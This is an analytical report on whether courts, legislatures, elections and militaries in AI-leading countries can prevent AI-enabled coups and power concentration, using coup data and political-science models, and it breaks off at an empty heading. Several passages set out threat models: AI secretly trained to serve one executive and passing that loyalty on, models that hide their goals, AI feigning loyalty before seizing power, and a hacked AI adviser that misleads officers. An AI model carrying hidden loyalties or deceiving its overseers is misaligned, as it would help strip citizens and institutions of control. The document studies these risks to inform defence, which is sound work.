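# Democratic institutions in AI-leading countries and the risk that AI concentrates power

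## What is being estimated, and why democratic institutions enter into it

In writing about the risks of artificial intelligence, power concentration means that a very small group makes the important political decisions and nobody can effectively check it. Some dictatorships come close, but even a dictator depends on generals, police officers, tax collectors and engineers, any of whom may stall or change sides. Researchers who study advanced AI worry that it could do these people's work, so that a leader would no longer need their loyalty. How likely this is remains unsettled, and estimates depend largely on how far one trusts the courts, legislatures, elections and law-abiding armies of the countries that lead in AI to prevent this.

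Writers on the subject consider power concentration at different scales. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) covers a range from a liberal democracy turning authoritarian to a single country, company or person holding almost all power in the world. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, focuses on the far end of that range, where a handful of people decide everything important about the future. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, add that the arrangement must disempower a majority of people and be too entrenched for anyone to contest or reverse. Each added condition lowers the probability. As 80,000 Hours points out, no government today makes all the important decisions, so someone is more likely to capture one government than to concentrate power globally.

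### Five outcomes with different odds

Power can concentrate without anyone seizing it. 80,000 Hours imagines a future in which the US government puts all AI development under a council of officials and company executives. The executives' AI systems gradually come to draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and filter what the other members read. By 2035 the executives could take over the council outright but don't need to.

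An AI-enabled coup is more abrupt. A small group seizes state power, relying on AI for work that once needed many human supporters. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought, describes a fictional head of a government AI project who secretly makes the military's AI systems loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the project head sends combat robots to surround the White House.

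In an executive coup, a sitting head of government illegally removes the remaining limits on his or her own power. Political scientists usually call this a "self-coup", and Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, reserves that term for power grabs that are rapid as well as illegal. President Kais Saied of Tunisia carried one out in July 2021 by shutting down parliament, and he was still in power more than three years later. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea attempted one on 3 December 2024 by declaring martial law and sending elite troops to occupy key institutions, but parliament voted against him and the attempt collapsed within hours.

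Backsliding is a gradual weakening of democratic limits on those in power, usually by an elected government, and much of it is legal. In 2017 Bolivia's courts cleared President Evo Morales to run again despite a term limit. John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, political scientists who maintain a dataset of coups, regard the ruling as a blow to democracy, but in a December 2024 Asia Times article they declined to count it as a coup because the procedure was constitutional.

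Breakdown is the end of democracy in a country, so that those in power can no longer be voted out. It can happen suddenly or gradually. Mali had held elections for twenty years when soldiers took power in March 2012, while Venezuela lost its democracy over years of erosion under elected presidents.

The historical frequencies of these outcomes differ enormously. Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021), in *How democracies prevail*, examined every democracy from 1900 to 2019 and found that a substantial and lasting decline began 96 times, or once for every 46 years that a democracy spent at risk, but most of the completed declines ended in breakdown. Executive coups are rarer. Chin and Wright count 46 by democratically elected leaders since 1945, and Goldsmith counts 147 by national leaders of every kind between 1950 and 2022. There have been no AI-enabled coups, so forecasters lack a base rate,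 the frequency in comparable past cases that they would normally start from.

The boundaries are also less firm than the definitions suggest. 80,000 Hours calls the line between backsliding and an executive coup "blurry and political", and Goldsmith found large discrepancies among the existing lists. Chin and Wright's list of self-coup attempts includes a disputed American entry, Donald Trump's pressure on local officials and Vice President Mike Pence to overturn the 2020 election. Forecasters start with either one American attempt in living memory or none, depending on whether they accept that entry.

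### The institutions at issue

Democracies rely mainly on six institutions to prevent these outcomes. Institutional strength means how well these institutions constrain the executive in practice, regardless of what is written in the constitution.

| Institution | What it can stop | Who has to play their part |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Orders and laws that exceed the leader's powers | Officials who carry out the ruling |
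| Legislature | Spending and emergency rule that it rejects; in many countries, the leader's stay in office | Agencies and troops that respect its votes |
| Elections | Rule by a leader whom the voters have rejected | Local officials who count honestly, and security forces that accept the result |
| Civil service | Use of tax, police and licensing powers against opponents | Officials who delay, refuse or disclose |
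| Armed forces | Violence against parliament, courts or voters | Officers and soldiers who refuse unlawful orders |
| Federalism (power shared between national and regional governments) | Control of every police force and election office from one centre | Governors and regional officials who withhold help |

The right-hand column is where AI comes in. All six safeguards are at least partly cooperation-dependent, meaning they limit power only because people who are asked to break them can refuse. A court has no troops, for example, so its ruling binds a president only because marshals, clerks and generals treat it as binding. A self-enforcing safeguard instead holds because the powerful can't break it or would suffer for breaking it, even if they don't need any official or soldier to consent. One example would be a military AI system that refuses illegal orders and that no single commander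 can retrain.

### The countries that matter

Location matters because a coup in the leading AI country might affect other countries too. Forethought argues that very rapid AI progress could let one country dominate all others, so whoever seized that country could go on to control the rest of the world. It names the United States as the current leader and China as a possible successor.

The United States leads in AI models, chips and computing capacity. Forethought noted in April 2025 that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all American or American-owned, had ever topped the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a hard science test for AI models. These three companies still make the strongest public models. Stead and Hobbs report that the American firm Nvidia accounted for 83% of the value of AI chips sold in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds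 of the world's computing capacity for AI.

Several other democracies have something the leading AI countries need. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to Stead and Hobbs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits on them. South Korea supplies most of the specialised memory that AI chips use, Japan supplies chemicals and equipment for chip factories, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. These dependencies are a separate check on power, since a leader who took control of the US government would still not control Taiwan's factories. But the check would be slow, because chips already installed in American data centres would keep working.

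China needs separate treatment because it has no democracy to break down. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) places it among the lowest-scoring countries in the world on the Liberal Democracy Index, which rates the quality of elections, limits on the executive and protection of rights on a scale from 0 to 1. China's leader still needs the support of the party elite, the army and the security services, and AI could change that dependence.

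### Two opposed starting points

A forecaster can start from the historical record, which is reassuring. 80,000 Hours ranks power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but it accepts that democracies seldom slide all the way to dictatorship and that mature democracies almost never have coups. Chin and Wright attribute the rarity of self-coups in old democracies to "democratic capital", the civic habits and associations that build up over a long democratic history. On this view, risk is low where institutions are strong, and a forecaster should raise the estimate only if those institutions show signs of weakening. The United States shows such signs. Nord and colleagues no longer class it as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years, although they find its elections stable so far. So even a forecaster who relies on the historical record has to decide whether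 the United States still belongs among the safest democracies.

Those who hold the opposing view accept the same record but interpret it differently. In every case in it, whoever wanted to seize power had to recruit people, and mature democracies were safe largely because their soldiers stayed loyal to the constitution and expected other soldiers to do the same. Forethought claims that AI may remove the need for recruits. If so, the many years without a seizure of power reflect how hard it was to find willing accomplices, and they are little evidence about the risk from a leader who doesn't need any.

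There are reasons to accept this second view only in part. AI may never become capable enough to replace an army. Forethought also does not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, because there will be pressure to make them follow the law, above all in government and the military. The most likely sources of that pressure are the legislatures, courts and officials whose later usefulness is in doubt. A parliament that still controls the budget, for example, can refuse to pay for a robot force that answers to one person. Strong institutions might therefore protect a country by shaping the AI before it arrives, even if they could do nothing against it afterwards. Forethought's scenarios show how this could fail. In one, a court under pressure from the head of state allows the automation of government to go ahead. In another, a country facing tension with a rival power rushes autonomous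 weapons into service before anyone has settled whether they should put the law or their commander first.

The disagreement is therefore about whether institutional strength, measured before advanced AI, predicts resilience once a leader no longer needs officials and soldiers to cooperate.

### Attempts and successes

Institutions can lower the risk of a power grab by making it less likely that anyone tries, and by making it less likely that an attempt works. In symbols,

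P(seizure) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt),

where the last term is the chance of success given that somebody has tried. Some invented numbers show why the two need separate treatment. Suppose that over some period a country with weak institutions faces a 10% chance of an attempt and an 80% chance that it succeeds, for a total risk of 8%. Strong institutions might bring these down to 2% and 20%, for a total of 0.4%. If automation then restores the 80% chance of success and leaves everything else alone, the risk rises fourfold, to 1.6%. It is unlikely to leave everything else alone, because leaders who see that an attempt would work have more reason to make one. Forethought thinks many would-be usurpers are opportunists of this kind, who act only when a clear opening presents itself.

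Records of past coups count attempts and successes separately. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 472 coups that succeeded between 1945 and early 2026, 408 that failed, and 281 conspiracies that never led to an attempt. About 54% of attempts succeeded. For self-coups by elected leaders, Chin and Wright put the success rate above four in five. It would be a mistake to apply that figure directly to the United States or Britain. Leaders who expect the army and their own party to desert them mostly do not try, so the recorded attempts come disproportionately from countries where they had a good chance of success. Yoon was an exception, as he acted without first having his party leaders' support. GIGA Focus Asia (2025) still treats his case as a warning, because the attempt took place in a democracy with well-developed institutions.

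Boese and colleagues split democratic resilience in a similar way, into avoiding a decline and avoiding breakdown once a decline is under way. Countries whose courts constrain the executive tend to do better at both stages, while wealthier countries tend to do better only at the first. These stages correspond only loosely to attempts and successes, since a decline can begin without any single attempt to seize power. Still, the findings suggest giving less weight to a country's wealth once its democracy has begun to deteriorate, without reducing the weight given to its courts.

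### Kinds of evidence

Nobody has yet tried to seize a state with an automated army, so all the evidence is indirect. Theory explains why soldiers and officials can stop a power grab, and so which safeguards automation would weaken, but it gives no probabilities. Historical statistics give probabilities for democracies of a given age and wealth, but they come from a world where leaders still needed human soldiers and officials. Expert ratings such as the Liberal Democracy Index track each country every year, so they can show a decline that estimates based on age and wealth would miss.

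Legal analysis establishes what a president may order and who may lawfully refuse, but not whether anyone would refuse. The evidence on that comes from surveys of soldiers and from case studies. Soldiers risk nothing by saying in a survey that they would refuse. In the case studies, refusal was dangerous, but the studies cover only a few countries, most of them unlike the United States.

Two further kinds of evidence deal with AI directly: records of how governments already use it, and forecasts. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traced six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China and found authoritarian features in both democracies and autocracies, so a good democracy score does not guarantee restrained use. Such systems do not yet replace most soldiers and officials. Forecasts are the only evidence that quantifies the outcome itself,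 but no forecaster has a track record on events that have never happened.

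## Why officials and soldiers can stop a power grab, and what automation changes

In a democracy, leaders who command armies leave office when they lose an election. The political scientist Adam Przeworski (1999) calls this a miracle in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*. He argues that winners and losers both follow the rules out of self-interest rather than virtue, because each side expects to do worse by fighting. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, meaning that no one gains by changing course as long as the others don't.

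Przeworski reduces elections to a coin toss. The winner governs for a term and takes more than half of whatever there is to divide, the loser gets the rest, and both know that another toss will follow. A loser who rebels might win everything at once but gives up the chance of winning later tosses peacefully. Democracy lasts if

D_W > R_W and D_L > R_L,

where D is what the winner (W) or the loser (L) expects from carrying on under the rules, and R is what that side expects from a violent struggle.

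An example with invented numbers shows how military technology could change an election winner's incentives. Suppose the winner takes 60% and the loser 40%, each side is equally likely to win each later election, and a share received one term later is worth 90% of the same share today. The current winner then expects 0.6 now and 4.5 from all later terms, for a total of 5.1. Holding everything forever would be worth 10. If a winner who cancels the next election has a 50% chance of prevailing, and losses from the fight equal 2, cancelling is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3, so the election goes ahead. A robot army might raise the chance to 90% and cut the losses to 1. Cancelling is then worth 8, and the winner has no selfish reason to hold the election.

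Przeworski's reason for choosing leaders by vote rather than by coin toss is that votes roughly forecast who would win a war. If citizens are about equally strong, the side with more votes would probably beat the side with fewer, so the losers have good reason to accept the result. He adds that the forecast fails once the ability to wage war becomes "professionalized and technical". Professional armies had weakened the link between votes and force long before he wrote, but many democracies survived that. A likely reason is that professional soldiers are also citizens, and no leader can be sure they would fire on the majority. Replacing those soldiers with robots would remove that uncertainty.

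Przeworski's *Democracy as an equilibrium* (2005) argues that rich democracies are also stable because their political parties have too much to lose in a struggle for dictatorship. This restraint depends on the struggle being destructive, not on soldiers refusing orders. A quick automated seizure that left the economy intact would put less at risk.

### Citizens, supporters and officials

Przeworski treats winners and losers as blocs, but real citizens have to find a way to act together. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats defending rights as a coordination problem among citizens with different interests. Suppose a ruler can survive the anger of either of two groups but not both. He takes property from one group and gives some of it to the other. The two groups could remove him together, but the victims won't revolt alone and the beneficiaries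 prefer to stand aside, so he stays in power. On Weingast's account, a democracy is stable only if officials find it in their own interest to respect its limits.

Citizens may also accept a seizure of power that they would have opposed beforehand. Political scientist Naunihal Singh gave the example of Mali in a 2014 article for Good Authority, a politics site. A majority of Malians disliked military rule, yet 64% of respondents were satisfied that the coup had succeeded. Singh found no evidence that public opinion affects coups.

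Selectorate theory focuses on the supporters a ruler can't do without. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They distinguish the selectorate, everyone with some say in who leads, from the winning coalition, the members of the selectorate whose support keeps the leader in office. Democratic leaders need too many supporters to bribe one by one, so they offer things that benefit everybody, such as roads and schools. A junta that needs only a few dozen officers can pay them privately.

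Supporters in a small coalition also tend to be loyal, because someone who deserts to a challenger may not get a place in the challenger's coalition. If governing takes 100 supporters from a pool of 1,000 eligible people, a deserter has about a 10% chance of a place. If automation reduces the number needed to 10, the chance falls to 1%. Automation could therefore change a leader's behaviour well before it made every supporter dispensable, since the leader would have fewer people to please and those few would have more reason to stay loyal.

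Officials matter because they carry out the orders. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, modelled a ruler who picks a policy and administrators, including police and soldiers, who decide how hard to work on it. If the policy is illegal, each administrator faces an expected cost of

t × s × K,

where t is the chance that the ruler loses power, s is the chance that a later government then holds this administrator to account, and K is the penalty, which grows with the administrator's own effort. The chance t falls as average effort rises, because a ruler whose police work hard is more likely to survive.

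Two stable outcomes are therefore possible. If officials expect their colleagues to work hard on illegal orders, the ruler looks safe, punishment looks unlikely, and it makes sense for them to work hard too. If they expect their colleagues to drag their feet, the ruler looks likely to fall and it makes sense to do the same. In Dragu and Polborn's numerical example, officials put an effort of 2 into legal orders and either 1.88 or 0.59 into illegal ones. A ruler who expects 1.88 obeys the law only if it keeps him within 0.12 units of the policy he wants, while one who expects 0.59 accepts a gap of up to 1.41. Without penalties, officials would not restrain the ruler, but most of the restraint comes from what they expect of one another.

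Dragu and Polborn's example extends easily to machines, which they did not consider. Suppose obedient AI systems take over some of the jobs and work at the full effort level of 2 whatever they are ordered to do. With 10% of the jobs automated, the remaining officials can still settle on foot-dragging, at an effort of about 0.76. With 12% automated, they can't, because the ruler has become so likely to survive that each official does better by working harder. Their effort ends up at about 1.88. The exact threshold depends on the numbers chosen for the example, and a real one could be far higher. The more reliable finding is that automating some officials' jobs makes the ruler safer, which weakens the resistance of the others.

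This makes it hard to predict resilience from past institutional strength. Dragu and Polborn point out that a country with weaker penalties may respect the law more than one with stronger penalties, if its officials expect each other to resist. Ratings of how well institutions constrain a leader measure how officials behave now, not how much automation it would take for them to stop resisting.

### Coups as contests over expectations

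Soldiers in a coup face a similar problem and have much less time to solve it. Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. The attempts include failures, which scholars usually neglect, according to a review in War on the Rocks. Singh describes coups as coordination games, in which each officer wants to do what the others do and so acts on a guess about what they will do. He rejects the views that coups are battles won by the stronger side or that they resemble elections won by the more popular one.

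Plotters therefore try to influence those guesses. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, they try to convince the armed forces that almost everyone has already joined and that any resistance is minor, for example by seizing the main radio station. Singh calls this "making a fact". Australian Outlook's review of Singh's book notes that coups led by higher-ranking officers succeed more often. This fits the theory, since a general's claim to speak for the army is easier to believe than a sergeant's.

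The law professor Kenneth Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, objects that social context has to come before game theory. He argues that a country where bloodless coups are routine needs a different analysis from one where a coup is a complete break with legitimacy. But Singh's theory can include context as officers' initial expectations. In an old democracy, officers expect each other to stay loyal, so a plotter who captures a television studio convinces hardly anyone.

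Automation could change officers' expectations about which side will win. A leader with robot units doesn't need to bluff about having forces that will move on command, and officers who know this have to reconsider who is likely to win. Forethought also imagines plotters hacking an AI adviser that most of a country's officers rely on, so that it tells them all at once that the coup has broad support and is already complete. This could work better than a false radio broadcast, because each officer would get the message from a source that had been right before. It would work less well on officers who used several advisers or could still telephone each other.

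### How AI could replace the people a leader needs

Forethought describes how one person could gain control of enough AI and robots to seize a state. Its argument assumes that the AI outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and that the robots can do a soldier's job.

AI workers could be openly loyal to a single leader. Leaders have to earn and keep the allegiance of human employees, which spreads power through a society, but an AI workforce can be built to obey. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief has a respectable argument for building it that way, since soldiers are also supposed to follow his lawful orders. A system that refuses unlawful orders is hard to specify because it has to judge what is lawful when the president and the courts disagree, and commanders may be reluctant to trust it with that judgment. Forethought notes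 that today's military AI only follows instructions, while human operators are responsible for legality. If a military removed the operators and kept that design, nobody would check whether orders were lawful.

In civilian government, obedient AI systems would make up for staff shortages as well as replace officials who might refuse orders. Many governments have legal powers that they seldom use in full because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could apply tax, licensing and campaign laws in full to opponents and leniently to friends.

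Rules about whom the AI serves would fail if someone had secretly trained it to serve him instead. Forethought worries most that company executives would do this. A chief executive whose AI researchers answer only to him could order them to hide a loyalty in the next generation of systems. Each generation would then hide it in the next, until an army bought one of these systems. Researchers have already built experimental models that conceal their goals until they can act on them. In April 2025 Forethought considered the deception in such models basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. It expects detection methods to improve as well, but auditors may have to work with weaker AI than the company they are auditing.

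Exclusive access to the most capable AI could help someone seize power even without robots. Rising costs could leave only a few leading projects, and automating research could leave only a few executives in each with full access. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. Someone with sole use of those copies could have them look for flaws in the army's AI systems, or secretly build drones in automated factories. Building a private army is hard to hide today because it takes many people and a long time.

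These possibilities reinforce one another, but some are much harder for a plotter to carry out than others. To get openly obedient systems, a leader only has to win an argument about procurement. A hidden loyalty has to go undetected in every audit for years. A secret army requires a technological lead large and long enough to design and build weapons before anyone reacts. If this ordering is right, the leader to watch most closely is one who already has legal command of the armed forces.

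The same dependence could disappear without anyone plotting to seize power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people influence governments and economies deliberately, for example by voting, and also without trying, because these systems can't function without human work. Workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century. If AI did most of that work, a state could fund itself mainly by taxing AI profits and would have little reason to care whether its citizens had any say. Competition would push every company and government in this direction, including those whose leaders didn't want more power.

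Forethought compares this with the "resource curse", the tendency of governments that live on oil or minerals to become less accountable. But Norway was already a settled democracy when it discovered large oil reserves in 1969, and it remained one, so institutions that exist before the money arrives can survive the incentive to weaken them. Norway still needed its citizens as workers, soldiers and officials, though. No state has ever managed without them, so nobody can say how much voting would achieve by itself. Kulveit and colleagues think people find it hard to recognise how much they owe to being needed because states have always needed them.

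### An order that passes through ten people

A simple calculation shows how much refusals can matter. Imagine an illegal order that has to pass through ten people, from the leader's lawyers down to the officer at the gate. Each refuses with probability 0.2, regardless of what the others do, and a single refusal stops the order. The leader succeeds with probability

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, or 11%.

If systems that always obey replace seven of the ten people, the order needs the consent of only three and goes through with probability 0.8³, or about 51%. The leader's chances rise almost fivefold, even though each remaining person is as likely to refuse as before.

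This result depends heavily on whether the ten people decide independently. If they all watch each other and either all obey or all refuse, the order goes through 80% of the time with either ten humans or three. Automation then changes nothing until it replaces the last person, when the probability rises to 100%. The reality is probably between these extremes. If officials act as a bloc half the time and independently the other half, automating seven of the ten positions raises the probability from about 45% to about 66%. Singh's officers and Dragu and Polborn's administrators all base their decisions partly on what their colleagues will do, so the fivefold increase is at the upper end of the range for this example, not a typical result.

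Other simplifications may understate the leader's chances. A leader can dismiss an official who refuses and try another, so 11% may be too low even without AI. The three remaining humans may also become more compliant once they know a machine could replace them. If their probability of refusing halved to 0.1, the order would succeed 73% of the time.

The calculation also shows that protection depends on which roles the remaining people hold. Three officials who are only notified afterward add none, even if they would have refused, while one person who must approve any weapon's use may add as much as a whole department. Depending on which roles it automates, a military could therefore keep much of the protection after automating most of its work, or lose nearly all of it after automating a small part.

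### What "self-enforcing" means when people are no longer needed

Political scientists often call democracy self-enforcing, meaning that its rules need no outside enforcer. The rules still depend on people whose resistance would hurt the leader. In Weingast's theory, officials respect limits because citizens would otherwise resist together. In Przeworski's, incumbents hold elections because the other side could fight, and in Dragu and Polborn's model, the ruler obeys the law because administrators would otherwise delay carrying out orders. A limit can therefore be self-enforcing in this sense and still be cooperation-dependent, because it would stop working if the leader no longer needed those people. The table calls a limit self-enforcing only if it would hold without them.

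| Safeguard | Type | Why it restrains a leader | If obedient AI does the state's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by soldiers, police and officials | Cooperation-dependent | The leader needs them to act | Disappears wherever AI has taken over the job |
| Court rulings and votes in parliament | Cooperation-dependent | Officials and officers treat them as binding | Work only if those who control the AI accept them |
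| Strikes and mass protest | Cooperation-dependent | The state needs workers, and police may refuse to use force | Become weaker on both counts |
| Armed forces under separate command | Mixed | Their commanders may fight back | Still work if no one person can command or hack both sides |
| Foreign suppliers of chips and equipment | Mostly self-enforcing | They can stop deliveries from abroad | Still work, but slowly |
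| Fear of a costly struggle | Mostly self-enforcing | Powerful people have much to lose | Depends on how many of them control capable AI |
| Military AI that rejects unlawful orders | Self-enforcing if the leader can't retrain it | The force itself won't move | Works only if someone installs it in time |

Most of what democracy ratings measure falls under the cooperation-dependent rows. The ratings are still useful because courts and parliaments can affect who controls the AI in the first place. But a high score that depends on obedient marshals and honest election clerks is weak evidence about a government that has replaced them with AI.

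### How few soldiers are enough

History suggests that a leader would not have to automate an entire army before attempting a power grab. Erica De Bruin, a political scientist who studies how governments prevent coups, cites cases in which 150, 60 and even 10 soldiers were enough. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* opens with a passage from her book explaining that plotters who have coordinated widely in advance may not need to move troops at all and can simply announce that they have taken power. Forethought uses the history of small coups to argue that even a partly automated military could be dangerous.

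The inference is only partly sound. Ten soldiers who take a palace can't hold a country by themselves. The small groups in these cases succeeded because thousands of others stayed in barracks or went along, as Singh's theory predicts, so the attitude of the majority was decisive. A few hundred robots in Washington or London would still face large human forces whose members expected each other to resist. But a plotter with robots wouldn't have to recruit ten soldiers, any of whom might talk or lose their nerve. A leader with an obedient robot unit could act without warning and keep the unit in place while everyone else worked out what to do.

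Other armed units are the most obvious obstacle to a power grab. De Bruin used data from many countries and 16 case studies to test whether coups can be stopped by "counterbalancing", which means setting up security forces outside the regular military. Hamilton College's *De Bruin Publishes on Preventing Coups d'état* reports that coup attempts are less likely to succeed where such forces exist, mainly because some soldiers then have an incentive to resist. The protection therefore depends largely on human choices, so it might not carry over to two robot forces that run on the same company's AI. Counterbalancing also gives less protection against an executive coup, because the rival forces often answer to the same head of state.

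A leader attempting a power grab would also have to deal with data centre owners, electricity suppliers and ambitious rivals. Any of them might cut off a service, or use their own AI to expose or block the attempt. Forethought agrees that a small group would struggle to seize a country in which everybody could use equally capable AI. The risk therefore depends heavily on how many independent people control capable AI. A heavily automated state with several independent people in control of its AI could be safer than a less automated one in which a single office controls everything. But owners can't be counted on to defend the constitution. They may give in to threats, and in some of Forethought's scenarios the owner is the one who seizes power.

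The legal scholar Scott Veitch argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that AI will make authoritarian states "more not less insecure". Such states control people through fear and loyalty, and he thinks neither works on autonomous AI agents. A government can't imprison software or appeal to its patriotism, and the agents can copy themselves, move across borders or be hacked. Automation also leaves the regime with growing numbers of unemployed and angry citizens.

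Veitch gives reasons for this but does not test it, and he is writing about AI agents that have escaped human control, while Forethought's do what one person wants. A leader would not need threats or patriotism to control AI that reliably obeys. Which description fits will depend on how well developers learn to control advanced AI. If developers fail, Veitch expects democracies to fare no better than dictatorships. Forethought also considers a leader who stages a coup with AI that only pretends to be loyal. The coup might succeed until the AI took power for itself. That risk could make a cautious leader less willing to attempt a coup, though it would not help citizens after one.

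## Historical statistics on the breakdown of rich and old democracies

Dozens of democracies collapsed between 1950 and 1999, and none of them was rich. Forecasters often start from this record because it shows how frequently democracy has ended in countries like the United States, Britain and Japan. The record supports less certainty than people often claim, and it covers the end of democracy rather than the gradual weakening that may come first.

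### The income threshold

Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, classified the regimes of 135 countries as democracies or dictatorships for each year from 1950 to 1990. They left out six countries that got at least half their income from oil. Poor democracies turned out to be fragile. With an income below $1,000 per head, a democracy had a 12.5% chance of falling in any given year and could expect to last eight years. The chance was 5.7% between $1,001 and $2,000, and 0.9% between $5,001 and $6,000. The richest democracy to fall was Argentina's, at an income of $6,055. Above that level, 32 democracies spent a total of 736 years and none fell, even when their economies were shrinking. (These are 1985 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries, not 1975 dollars as some later writers assume.)

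Wealth did not seem to turn dictatorships into democracies. Dictatorships lasted for years in Singapore, East Germany and Taiwan at incomes above $5,000. Rich countries were mostly democratic because democracies survived there, whatever had brought them about. Przeworski's *Capitalism, Development, and Democracy* (2004) extended the count to 1999 and found that 35 democracies had spent a combined total of about 1,000 years above the threshold, and still none had failed.

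Brownlee and Miao's *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) covered a longer period, from 1920 to 2019, with 5,563 country-years (one country observed for one year). It estimated that an average democracy of the early 21st century had slightly over a one-in-three chance of surviving another twenty years with an income of $1,000 per head, a 75% chance at $10,000 and a 97% chance at $20,000, which implies a risk of about 0.15% a year. But by then the record had exceptions. When Turkey stopped meeting the minimum standard for a democracy, at some point between 2016 and 2018, it was about 70% richer than Argentina had been in 1975. Brownlee and Miao also list the Maldives, where opponents irregularly deposed the president in 2012.

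### How much a clean record can prove

A run without failures doesn't show that the risk is zero. If every country-year carries the same risk p, the chance of seeing no failures in N country-years is (1 − p)^N. The highest risk that still leaves a 5% chance of such a lucky run is approximately

p = 3/N,

which statisticians use as a 95% upper bound. The 736 years that Przeworski and Limongi counted allow a risk of up to 0.41% a year, and the 1,000 years to 1999 allow up to 0.30%. Over ten years these come to about 4% and 3%.

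If all 35 countries had stayed above the line, the total would have reached 1,500 country-years without a failure around 2014, lowering the bound to 0.2%. But at least one country fell below it. With one failure in 1,500 country-years the bound is about 0.32%, and with two it is about 0.42%. Newly rich democracies would add some years to the total, but the period since 1999 has done little to lower the bound.

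The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but advanced AI might affect every rich democracy within a few years. For a shared shock like that, 1,000 country-years spread over fifty calendar years count as only about fifty observations, and the upper bound rises to 3/50, or 6% a year. The true risk was probably far lower, but counting the democracies that survived can't establish that.

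### Estimates for the United States

Daniel Treisman, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, gives a much lower estimate. In a 2018 article for Good Authority, he put the risk of democratic breakdown in the United States at less than 1 in 3,000 a year by 2016, or about 0.33% over ten years. By the same method, the risk was 78 times higher in Weimar Germany in 1932 and 203 times higher in Chile in 1972, the year before Pinochet's coup.

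No simple count could support a figure as low as 1 in 3,000, because that would take 9,000 country-years without a failure, or more than 250 years of observing 35 countries. In *Is democracy in danger?*, Treisman (2021) instead uses a survival model, which estimates a democracy's chance of failing in the coming year from characteristics such as income, economic growth, years of democracy, past breakdowns and how democratic its neighbours are. In one version, doubling a country's income cuts its risk by about a third, while each earlier breakdown multiplies the risk more than fourfold. These estimates come mostly from poorer and younger democracies, where failures did occur, and the model extends them to the United States. American income per head was about $55,000 in 2018, more than twice that of any democracy that had ever failed outside a foreign occupation.

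Treisman fitted the model to data up to 2017 and listed the 20 electoral democracies and 20 liberal democracies most at risk. The lists included four of the seven electoral democracies that failed in the next two years, and all four of the liberal democracies that lost that status. This is good evidence that the model ranks countries sensibly, but it doesn't show whether the risk for the safest countries is 1 in 3,000 or 1 in 300.

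The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as a breakdown. Treisman used four sources: Polity, which rates political competition and limits on the executive; the V-Dem ratings; the "free" status given by the nonprofit Freedom House; and the Lexical Index, which records whether a country holds competitive elections.

| Estimate | Yearly risk | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound from 736 years without failure (Przeworski and Limongi) | 0.41% | 4.0% |
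| Upper bound from 1,000 years without failure (Przeworski) | 0.30% | 3.0% |
| Average democracy with $20,000 per head (Brownlee and Miao) | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| United States loses Freedom House's "free" status (Treisman) | 0.6% | 5.8% |
| United States stops being a democracy, V-Dem (Treisman) | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| United States stops being a democracy, Polity (Treisman) | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| United States stops being a democracy, Lexical Index (Treisman) | 0.00002% | 0.0002% |

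Treisman's highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of 30,000. Part of the gap is reasonable, since a country can lose its "free" status and still hold elections that the government might lose. He warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously. He reached the same general conclusion in the published version, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023).

The model also estimated a low risk for Germany, which makes the German comparison less reassuring. Seventy-eight times 1 in 3,000 is 2.6%, so the model gave German democracy at least a 97% chance of surviving the year before Hitler took power. Such a model accounts for the Depression and the youth of the Weimar Republic but not for the Nazi party. It estimates how often democracy fails in countries of a certain type, so a forecaster who knows more about a particular country should be willing to adjust that estimate substantially.

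Polity's coders decided that the United States was no longer a democracy in 2020, two years after the last year for which Treisman had estimated the risk of breakdown at 1 in 2,500. He accepts that a very rare event may have occurred, but he argues that the decision contradicts Polity's own criteria and excludes it from his analysis. Americans voted out their government that year, which most people would take as evidence that the country was still a democracy. But anyone who accepted the coders' decision would have more reason to doubt Treisman's model than to believe that a 1-in-2,500 event had happened.

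Przeworski has been more openly doubtful about his own results. In February 2025, weeks into Donald Trump's second term, he applied his model to the United States. Given the country's high income and 23 changes of party in the presidency, the model estimated the risk of democratic breakdown at 1 in 1.8 million a year. Przeworski (2025) wrote in *Two days in Adam Przeworski's Diary* that neither his theory nor his statistics equipped him to understand what was happening, because he could find no precedent for a change of such scope following an election. Treisman also said in an interview, Gultasli's *Trump's Push for Executive Aggrandizement Puts Democratic Resilience to the Test*, that "we have to reserve judgment" on whether American democracy would defeat the challenge or decline over the long term. He saw considerable resistance to Trump but called the docility of Congress troubling.

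### Do declining democracies usually survive?

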